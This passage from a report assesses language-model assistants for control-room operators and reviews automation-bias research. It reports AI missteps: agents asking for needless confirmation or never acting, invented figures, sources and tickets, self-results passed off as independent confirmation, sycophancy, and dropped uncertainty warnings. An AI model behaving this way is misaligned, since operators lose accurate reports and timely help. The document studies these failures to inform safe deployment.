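This is strong evidence that a current model can manage a disturbed plant in simulation, but weaker evidence that it can diagnose the fault. Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model named the right cause in any of up to 12 calls during an episode, and by that generous measure Sonnet 5 was right in 85% of episodes. It named the cause in all 15 episodes that would otherwise have ended in a trip. But a fixed table of rules, given the same information and permitted actions, also prevented those trips while naming the cause in only 2 of the 15. The ready-made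 protective controls could rescue the plant even when the diagnosis was wrong, and they could handle every fault in the test.

Alhazmi also tested Sonnet 5 at a low reasoning setting, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across all four setups, 3 of 156 episodes ended in a trip. In 42 of the 60 episodes where the basic controls could cope by themselves, a model intervened when it should have waited. No serious harm followed in 41 of these, but in the other, GLM-5.2 mistook a passing disturbance for a compound fault and made changes that drained a vessel until the plant tripped.

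Whether a model acts on a problem can depend on what the software shows it. In one scenario, Sonnet 5 was shown a new target for product quality next to the current measurement, and it did nothing in all three runs while the product stayed far off target. When the software also displayed the difference between the two numbers, the model corrected the problem every time.

### An examination for reactor operators

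Licensing examinations let researchers test a model against a standard they did not write themselves. In July 2026, Hwang, Lee and Alam gave Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, 14 past papers of the US Generic Fundamentals Examination, which covers reactor physics, thermodynamics and plant components (*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, 2026). The papers, from 2015 to 2021, contain 697 usable multiple-choice questions with four options each. A human candidate must score at least 80% on a paper to pass, with no rounding up.

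| Gemma 4 31B (July 2026) | Questions right | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| With retrieval from government handbooks (better of two versions) | 64.56% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, without retrieval | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval (best version) | 79.77% | 8 of 14 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Hwang and colleagues used 3,577 questions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's question banks, with explanations written by another model, Gemini 3 Flash. They first removed exact copies of the test questions. Some close variants remained, but leaving those out of the scoring hardly changed the result.

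A model that averages 80% can still do much worse on some material. On questions about one 2015 paper, the best version scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that type of reactor. The original model scored less than 4 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions covered the material poorly. They warn that an assistant would sound just as confident about material it knew poorly.

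Fine-tuning did not help with diagrams either. On questions with a figure, the original model scored 71% and the best fine-tuned version 68%, while accuracy on text-only questions rose from 47% to 83%. There were too few questions with figures to show that training made the model worse at them, but there is no sign of the improvement that the overall score suggests. The overall 79.77% is therefore weak evidence that the model can help an operator follow a piping diagram.

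The examination shows that a model can recall and apply general engineering principles, which is useful when an operator asks why a pressure is rising. The examination does not cover emergency procedures, a plant's operating limits or site-specific systems. Human candidates also have to pass a site-specific written examination and an operating test. Each written question gives the relevant facts and possible answers and describes the plant at a fixed moment, so stale context cannot arise. A correct choice also gets full marks even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

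A low score is also limited evidence, because Hwang and colleagues chose a model small enough to run on one workstation with no internet connection, as many nuclear owners would require. Larger models may well do better. On *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a separate set of nuclear engineering questions published in June, leading models, including GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120B, scored similarly on factual questions. Scores varied more on calculations, where the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct got only about 3% right.

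### Choosing the right tool

In February 2026, *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) measured how often an agent picks the right tool when it studies whether a power grid can accept a new generator or a large new consumer. Engineers normally complete these planning studies long before anything is connected, so the work lacks the time pressure of a control room.

Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, the agent made the correct choice of tool in 42 of 50 cases (84%). Calling no tool could also be correct, for example when a request lacked essential information. The score doesn't measure whether the final advice was right.

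The agent handled all 15 incomplete requests correctly but only 11 of 16 complete ones. An earlier version had handled just 2 of the 15 incomplete requests correctly, often running a study on assumed values. Shamseldein then added ordinary software that stops and asks for missing details. This fixed the problem but also caused most of the remaining errors, because the agent now asked for confirmation it did not need. In a small trial of eight complete requests, the older GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation and never ran a study.

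A grid planner loses little by answering one more question. In the condenser case, each unnecessary question would use up part of the operator's thirteen minutes, while a wrong assumption could lead the operator to pursue the wrong fault. The right balance between asking and acting depends on how much time the operator has, and a single accuracy score doesn't measure whether an assistant gets that balance right.

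### Kinds of error

*Invented values.* While developing Grid-Mind, Shamseldein asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 how much extra load one point on the grid could take. It answered about 127 megawatts without running the tool that calculates the limit. The verified figure was 3.9 megawatts, about 33 times smaller. In a later test of eight such questions, neither DeepSeek-R1 nor DeepSeek-V3 invented a figure, even with the added protections switched off, so the original error doesn't show how often this happens. The agent also sometimes described its own results from earlier in the conversation as "historical studies", which made one calculation look like independent confirmation.

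A made-up source can be harder to spot than a made-up number. In June 2025, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues asked an Idaho National Laboratory assistant based on GPT-4o for the best publications on microreactors (*Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, 2025). One of the books it listed, with three named editors, does not appear to exist.

A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor but recommends a step that relies on a suspect flow reading, breaks a procedure or comes too late. In August 2026, Misra, Vyas and colleagues proposed this benchmark's method of scoring diagnosis and action separately, but they have not published scores for any model. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise list, among the remaining risks of such agents, actions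 that can be carried out but do not suit the plant's current state. A model can also give good advice without a full diagnosis, such as telling the operator to verify a sensor or call a supervisor when readings conflict.

Measured examples come from outside process control. In *STOCKTAKE*, a July 2026 test of agents managing a simulated supply chain, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly recognised that a port was congested. It then counted 104 units in transit as usable supply, including goods stuck behind that port, and ordered nothing although its stock had run out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure but ordered too much, requesting 80 units when weekly demand was about 20 and 117 were already on the way.

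In one of Kim's cases, the composition of a feed had changed, but Qwen 3.8 diagnosed the loss of a different feed. It kept that answer even after the specialist tool gave the correct diagnosis. Checking the numbers in an answer might not catch this error. Showing the operator both diagnoses, rather than only the final one, would at least reveal the conflict.

*Different answers to the same question.* Lybeck and colleagues asked their assistant in three slightly different ways for the stiffness of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy used in nuclear plants. It gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but the alloy's stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,090°C. None of the answers mentioned temperature, although the assistant correctly named it when asked what mattered most in determining the value.

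A question's purpose can change the answer far more than its wording can. In June 2026, Okumura's *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on business data in which two things rose or fell together but neither clearly caused the other. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of answers included a warning that the data did not establish a cause when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but only 6.7% to 18.3% did when it asked for practical advice. Asking the models to reconsider cause and effect brought most of the warnings back.

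Okumura did not test plant faults, but operators usually need practical advice, and several readings often move together during a plant upset. An assistant that leaves out uncertainty when asked what to do could present the first plausible cause as established.

Asking the same question again is an easy way to detect an unstable answer, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. In the feed case, Qwen 3.8 gave the same wrong diagnosis in all three calls.

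## Why operators accept bad advice or reject good advice

A wrong diagnosis like Qwen 3.8's can harm a plant only if an operator acts on it or loses time over it. Human oversight is therefore useful only if the operator can tell wrong advice from right. Psychologists have studied this ability for decades, mostly with much simpler aids than language models.

### Missed events and wrong commands

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, or to miss problems it leaves out. An operator who overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it makes an error of omission. In the condenser case, the operator could miss the falling drum level because the assistant mentioned only the pressure. An operator who follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, makes an error of commission. An example would be raising the reflux on the assistant's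 advice while the display shows the drum draining.

In *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, by pressing a particular button for each. Half the students also had an automated monitor, which announced events in short messages and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

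The monitor failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at each of six others. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students still performed better overall with the monitor, responding correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 without it. Skitka's averages imply that students with the monitor gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If those rates held, the monitor would have stopped improving performance once it failed on about a fifth of events. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and in a plant a single wrong command can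 outweigh many small improvements.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites Skitka and colleagues for much higher error rates of 55% for omissions and nearly 100% for commissions. But those figures come from a separate experiment in which Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots in a simulator.

### Failing to look

Someone who obeys a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka used written scenarios to separate these explanations. In one, a nuclear plant's gauges and its computer disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. Participants read what both sources reported and how reliable each was, then chose whether to shut the reactor down.

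On average, participants showed no preference for the computer over the gauges, and they gave more weight to a source when it was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors arise mainly because people fail to look for other evidence, not because they see it and dismiss it. The support for this is indirect because participants answered a questionnaire with no other task competing for their attention.

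In the reactor scenario, participants also tended to side with whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially when doing nothing might endanger the public. This preference for action is often sensible for a reactor, but it could lead an operator to accept an unnecessary setpoint change. Alhazmi's models often intervened when they should have waited, so the operator and the assistant could share this weakness.

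In the flight simulator, students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for watching made more errors of both kinds. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) also treats attention as central to the problem. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in a control room during an upset.

### Trust and reliance

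In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from disuse, which means neglecting it when it would help. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because designers set the warning threshold without considering how rare the fault is.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. After the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. People may also abandon an aid too soon after seeing it fail. Qadir and Mumtaz describe "algorithm aversion", the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes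 the same mistake.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and Skitka's results illustrate the difference. Her students underestimated the monitor but still followed it when it was wrong. They thought it announced about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. Asking operators how much they trust an assistant may therefore reveal little about whether they will follow its advice.

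Calibrated trust means relying on an assistant as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. Matching average trust to average accuracy is not enough. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the automation's ability changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows the function in use and the current conditions.

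The fine-tuned Gemma model that Hwang and colleagues tested was much weaker on questions with a figure than on text-only questions. An operator whose trust was specific to each kind of task would check its reading of a piping diagram more carefully than its explanation of boiling. If the operator trusted it equally on everything, that trust might match the model's average score but would be too high for diagrams.

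### The operator as a detector of wrong advice

*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using signal detection theory to compare people's trust in a language model with the model's trustworthiness. The theory describes how someone separates a signal from background noise, such as an aircraft from clutter on a radar screen. For an operator reviewing recommendations, the signal is wrong advice and the correct response is to reject it.

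Two proportions describe the operator's decisions. The hit rate H is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator refuses, and the false alarm rate F is the share of good recommendations that the operator refuses. From these come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that suspicion follows one bell curve for good recommendations and another for wrong ones, and that the two curves overlap and have the same width.

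Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells wrong advice from good advice. It is zero if the operator refuses both equally often, and it rises as the curves for wrong and good advice separate. The criterion, c, measures how suspicious the operator must be before refusing advice. A positive c means the operator leans towards accepting advice, and a negative c means the operator leans towards refusing it.

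Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The operator reviews them in calm conditions and then reviews a similar set during alarm floods, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read and answer them. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative example | Calm conditions | Alarm floods |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused | 40 of 50 (H = 0.80) | 20 of 50 (H = 0.40) |
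| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 30 |
| Good recommendations refused | 57 of 950 (F = 0.06) | 38 of 950 (F = 0.04) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| Criterion c | 0.36 | 1.00 |

During the floods, the operator becomes both worse at spotting wrong advice and more inclined to accept any advice. The operator lets through three times as many wrong actions and refuses only 58 recommendations in total, down from 97. An owner who tracked only refusals might think that the operator and assistant were working together better.

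Telling the operator to be more suspicious would change only the criterion, which is how readily they reject advice. At the lower sensitivity (the ability to tell good advice from bad), the operator would have to reject about 243 good recommendations to catch 40 of the 50 wrong ones again, and some of those good recommendations might have prevented a trip. Raising sensitivity requires better evidence, more time or more skill.

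### Rare errors

Suppose the owner improves the assistant until only 5 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. With the same hit and false alarm rates as in calm conditions, the operator would catch 4 of the 5 and refuse about 60 good recommendations. The operator would then make about 15 unnecessary refusals for every justified one, up from fewer than two before the improvement, and would learn from experience that refusing is nearly always a mistake.

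Signal detection theory gives the criterion that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest:

c = (1/d′) × ln[K(1 − p)/p]

Here p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and K is the loss from refusing a good one divided by the loss from accepting a wrong one. If the two losses are equal and d′ stays at 2.40, the best criterion is 1.23 when 5% of the advice is wrong and 2.21 when 0.5% is. The operator would catch 49% of the wrong recommendations in the first case and 16% in the second. Even an attentive operator can therefore reasonably accept most of the wrong recommendations when they are rare.

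The same operator should catch more of the errors if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than refusing a good one. If it does 100 times as much harm, the operator should catch 97% of the errors when 5% of the advice is wrong and 82% when 0.5% is. But in the first case the operator would also refuse about 31% of the good advice, which few owners would tolerate from day to day.

A better assistant still makes the plant safer in this example. With equal costs, a tenfold drop in the assistant's errors reduces the wrong actions that get through by a factor of about six, from about 26 to 4 in every 1,000 recommendations, because the operator catches a smaller share of the errors. An operator who sees ten recommendations a shift would also see a wrong one only about once in 20 shifts, and so would get little practice in recognising them.

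Making the assistant less reliable would be a poor way to keep people alert. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people rely less on diagnostic automation as it becomes less reliable, but may keep relying on it below about 75% reliability, even when they would do better to ignore it. Kim's language models averaged below that level without the specialist tool.

### What language models change

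Skitka's monitor gave a short instruction with no reasons, whereas a language model can give a whole argument. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why this may encourage people to rely on the model too much. The model's confident tone, orderly structure and citations resemble those of an expert, even when it hallucinates. Good and bad advice therefore look more alike, which lowers d′ in the signal detection model.

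Language models also tend to agree with their users. An operator who asks whether the product pump has failed may get an argument that it has, when they need an independent opinion.

An answer can also be partly right, like the Texas assistant's report on its idle testbed. An operator who checked two or three of the report's numbers would have found them accurate and might have become more confident in its wrong conclusion.

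Operators can learn the habits of a single instrument, such as a level gauge that sticks when it is cold. A language model answers questions about gauges, pumps, regulations and chemistry in the same tone. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can create an illusion of competence in every subject. The versatility also makes it harder to develop the specific trust that Lee and See describe.

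Checking a long answer also takes time. An operator can check advice before acting on it only if

time to get the answer + time to check it + time to act ≤ time left

In the condenser case, an operator who asks for help three minutes after the fault has about ten minutes before the trip. If the answer takes a minute and a half and the action needs three minutes to have an effect, the operator has about five and a half minutes to check the advice. That may be enough time to compare some trends, but not to send someone across the site to look at the cooling-water supply. An operator who is also dealing with several alarms may not even check the trends.

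Operators may also accept bad advice because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The same could happen with industrial control systems if operators can approve a prepared command with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

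Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. In an older study reported by Lee and See, however, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but together they give an owner little reason to think that choosing sceptical operators would solve the problem.

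### Experts on their own tasks

Most of this evidence comes from students and other people without professional training in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of people using AI to analyse data. Nine found automation bias and four did not, and the bias was weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks in their own field. Experts can often judge the raw data themselves, so they depend less on the AI's explanation. A control room operator reading familiar trends might have the same advantage.

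An experiment with pathology experts measured the effect. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes how participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later analysis of 560 assessments made with the AI, reports that the experts moved across a 25% threshold to agree with it 67 times. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38.

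The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, with wrong AI advice overturning an expert's correct judgment in 38 of 560 cases. Some of those 560 cases could not have produced this error, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among the remaining cases must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

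Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. An operator who knows a distillation column thoroughly might do the same when a fault originates in its electrical supply. Qadir and Mumtaz describe the opposite danger for experts, who may rely on AI too little while novices rely on it too much. Over time, using an assistant may also erode the skill that protects an expert.

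### Changing the interface

One proposed remedy is for operators to record their own diagnosis before they see the assistant's. This gives them an independent view to compare with the advice and leaves a record of any change of mind. It takes little extra time when the assistant is slow, since an operator who must wait 90 seconds for an answer can spend part of that time choosing a likely cause from a short list.

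The pathology experts committed to an answer first, yet after seeing the AI's advice they still changed more correct judgments than wrong ones. The experiment had no group that saw the advice from the start, so it cannot show whether deciding first reduced the harm. Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn. The language models in Kim's study missed more corrections when given their own earlier diagnosis, although people may not react the same way. In an alarm flood, writing down a diagnosis could overload the operator.

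Another approach is to show the advice next to evidence that the operator can check quickly. For a condenser diagnosis, this could be a small display of the rising pressure, the fully open water valve and the falling drum level, all read directly from the control system. Skitka's scenario studies support this approach because automation bias did not appear when participants saw the automated advice and the other evidence together. A screen that shows both can have part of this effect because the operator does not have to search for the evidence.

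Telling people to check seems to do much less. In another simulator experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the monitor's instructions for half of them. Neither this prompt nor a second crew member made a difference to omission or commission errors. Telling students during training that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions.

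Showing more evidence can also burden operators. Ziadeh and Knoche found that some studies reported benefits from showing evidence against a recommendation, while others found only extra mental work. Overloaded users may accept the advice to avoid the effort, or stop using the system. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, an Idaho National Laboratory review for nuclear plants, that too much retrieved text can bury the important message. Operators are likely to find three relevant trends more useful than ten cited passages.

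A display of uncertainty could help operators decide which advice to check most carefully. Yamani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that they were running experiments on how colour-coded confidence affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. The benefit depends on whether the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that common measures of calibration mix this ability with a general tendency to sound confident or cautious. A model that labelled all its advice "uncertain" would make operators more hesitant without helping them find the errors. Confidence estimated from agreement among repeated answers can also fail, and would not have exposed the error that Qwen 3.8 made consistently.

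The assistant could also withhold advice when its confidence is low, a method called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study with hospital clinicians in which this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but caused clinicians to miss more real problems. They may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. A control room assistant could reduce this risk by displaying "no reliable diagnosis" next to the active alarms when it withholds advice.

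## Experiments with people using AI assistants for operational work

Experiments on automation bias measure how people respond when an aid is wrong. An owner considering an assistant also needs to know whether people do the whole job better with it, including when its advice is right. Several experiments have tested AI assistants on operational work, in which people watch a running system and respond to it.

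### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The experiment most like control-room work used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report how 92 volunteers handled three faults in the plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were staff who knew the process. Their average age was 25. They had an hour of training, then an hour to handle the three faults.

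The plant had 80 alarms. As Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, explain, four groups of 23 people each had a different display:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper booklet | No |
| 2 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | Paper booklet | No |
| 3 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | On screen | No |
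| 4 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | On screen | Yes |

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that combined two programs, neither of them a language model. One was an influence diagram, a map of causes, possible actions and consequences that experts had built from the physics of the plant. The other used reinforcement learning to suggest exact settings. Together they detected a fault early, warned of its consequences and showed a shortened procedure that fitted the plant's current state. The experiment can therefore show whether good, specific advice helps, but participants did not encounter a language model's long explanations or hallucinations.

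In the easiest fault, the pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to regulate a pump while switching to a slow-starting backup. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed, which set off an alarm flood and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants could not repair this fault from the console, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant had supposedly fixed the cooling.

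Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 people. Groups 3 and 4 differed only in whether participants had the AI. On both tank faults, participants with the AI reacted sooner, recovered the pressure faster and set off fewer alarms. On the nitrogen fault, they also set the pump more accurately and ended in safer states.

In the alarm flood, almost all of these benefits disappeared. The only significant difference was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms. They kept the reactor under control for no longer than participants without it, and possibly for less time (p = 0.06).

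In all three scenarios, the AI also made no significant difference to the share of participants who failed to control a fault. Its clear benefit was speed. Colouring the alarms by priority reduced failures in the alarm flood (p = 0.034), but Amazu and colleagues ran more than 30 tests for each pair of groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The differences in speed are too strong for chance to explain, but the effect of the colours may be due to chance.

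It is also unclear why the AI stopped helping during the alarm flood. That scenario involved a different part of the plant, a different goal and a fault whose effects participants could only delay. The number of alarms may have overwhelmed them, or there may have been little useful advice to give.

### Workload and awareness in the same plant

Abbas and colleagues compared the workload and situation awareness of participants with and without the AI. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. The paper reports 47 participants in total, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

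Participants with the AI reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance. They also looked more at the AI's suggestions and less at the procedures. The paper's abstract says situation awareness rose with the AI, but its results section says it fell, so the experiment can't settle whether the AI left people less aware of the plant, which is one of the main worries about such systems.

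A later analysis, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), examined physical signs of workload in 41 participants. After adjustment for each person's starting level, pupils were narrower in the group with the AI (p = 0.0029), which usually indicates less mental effort. Heart rate, temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils also respond to light, and the two groups looked at different screens, so the pupil result is modest support for participants' questionnaire answers.

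Recordings of the sessions help explain why the AI did not help more. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants who had the AI preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when time was short. Several did not notice its suggestion at first, and others skipped crucial steps in it. Participants who tried to follow both the AI and the procedure sometimes thought the two conflicted. They became confused, and some stopped using the AI.

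A control room assistant that summarises procedures could cause the same confusion. An operator who sees four steps from the assistant and nine in the official procedure has to work out whether the other five are unnecessary or were left out by mistake. Marking which official steps the assistant has left out, and why, could save that effort.

During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but they all kept responding to other alarms as well. If they could not follow simple advice from a supervisor in those conditions, better advice from an AI might not have helped much either.

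### A chatbot on a live network

Like industrial operators, network engineers monitor equipment and trace faults, although their mistakes rarely cause physical harm. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) describes 105 engineers who used a chatbot while building and running a network for a Tokyo trade show in 2025. The network had about 700 devices and provided internet access to exhibitors and visitors. The engineers were 27 experts who led the project, 41 junior engineers and 37 specialists from equipment vendors.

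The chatbot used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It could search design documents, read the team's work tickets and send commands to live routers and switches. Nakamura and Eguchi had disabled configuration changes, so the chatbot could investigate a fault but not fix it by reconfiguring a device.

Over two weeks, the engineers rated 389 answers, 265 of them (68.1%) positively. Success varied with the task:

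| Task | Positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Checking the status of equipment | 47 of 61 (77.0%) |
| Explaining a technology or command | 59 of 84 (70.2%) |
| Reviewing or writing configurations | 111 of 161 (68.9%) |
| Troubleshooting | 27 of 46 (58.7%) |
| Managing the project | 16 of 32 (50.0%) |

The chatbot did best when one or two commands could answer the question. In one harder request, an engineer asked for links that used a particular routing protocol but did not have their maximum packet size set to 9,000 bytes. The chatbot needed to find the links first and then check their settings, but it tried to do both with one command on each router and got no useful result. Of all its commands, 85.1% ran without a syntax error, though some of these could still have been the wrong commands for the question.

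The chatbot also invented information it could have looked up. When an engineer asked for the tickets assigned to one organisation, every ticket it listed was fictitious, although it had a tool for reading the real ones. In a plant, an invented maintenance ticket could lead an operator to believe somebody was already repairing a pump.

The 68.1% is limited evidence of how often the chatbot helped, because engineers rated only 9.7% of its 4,007 answers and chose which ones to rate. The true share of helpful answers could in principle be anywhere from 7%, if none of the unrated answers were helpful, to 97%, if all of them were. No group worked without the chatbot, so the study can't show whether it saved time or prevented mistakes.

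A positive rating also does not prove that an answer was correct. The junior engineers mostly asked the chatbot to explain technologies and configurations, and they would have had difficulty spotting errors in its explanations. They rated it about as highly as the project's experts did (69.8% and 71.2%). Vendor specialists, who had received slides but no in-person briefing, rated only 14 of 32 answers positively. Nakamura and Eguchi suggest that many of them did not know what the chatbot could do, although 32 ratings are too few to be sure.

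### Chatbots and dashboards

Operators already have screens full of trends and values, so an assistant has to be better than those screens for at least some questions. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot based on GPT-4o with a commercial factory dashboard. The 20 participants came from universities in Italy and the UK, and 18 had a background in computer science. Each completed four tasks with simulated factory data, two with each interface. Two tasks required finding a fact, and the other two required a decision, such as which cutting machine would save the most money if it switched itself off when idle.

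People using the chatbot were significantly faster on one factual task, by about 41%, and on the cutting machine decision, by about 46%. They were clearly more accurate only on the cutting machine decision. Neither interface had a clear advantage on the other decision task, choosing machines for an urgent order. Only ten people used each interface for any one task, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

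Fifteen participants said they would choose the chatbot when speed mattered, and 3 said the dashboard. When confidence mattered, 18 chose the dashboard and nobody chose the chatbot alone. Several said they wanted to see the underlying values, and some had asked the chatbot the same question more than once to see whether its answer changed.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a GPT-4o chatbot or a dashboard for three tasks of increasing complexity. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 1.

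| Task | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Middle | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Hardest | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 0.47 | 0.50 |

People finished the easiest task faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard. They were slower with it on the other two tasks, but those differences could be due to chance. They were also slightly more accurate with the chatbot on the easiest task, but not on the hardest. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many values in view at once, while someone using a chatbot has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them.

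Managers with the chatbot reported less workload than dashboard users on every task, although the gap on the hardest task was less than half the gap on the easiest. On the hardest task, their decisions were no better than those of the dashboard users. Operators' survey reports that an assistant has made their work easier are therefore poor evidence that they are making better decisions.

All participants did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness, as well as complexity, may have affected the results. The factory data stopped at a fixed moment, so the experiment did not test the effect of stale context.

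### Defending a simulated site

In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the simulation company CAE were asked to protect an industrial site. They sent a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to deal with intruders, accidents and false alarms. None of the participants had military experience. Of the experiments in this section, this one had the subject furthest from control-room work, but its pace was in some ways the most similar.

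The adviser combined three OpenAI models. One drew up an overall plan at the start, another suggested the next step within about ten seconds of a change, and the third answered typed questions. Participants completed one easy and one hard scenario with the adviser and one of each without it. The easy scenarios had five threats, one after another, and the hard ones had fourteen, several of which could be active at once.

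Price and colleagues judged most of the advice credible, though they did not score its accuracy. It still brought no measurable improvement:

| Result | Easy, no adviser | Easy, adviser | Hard, no adviser | Hard, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Average time before investigating | 41 seconds | 48 seconds | 73 seconds | 73 seconds |

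In the hard scenario, people investigated on average about two fewer of the fourteen threats with the adviser than without it. This was the only significant difference in the table between the two conditions. They resolved about as many threats either way, so the loss was in threats they never looked at. A similar loss in a control room would be an operator who deals with the alarm the assistant is discussing and never opens the others.

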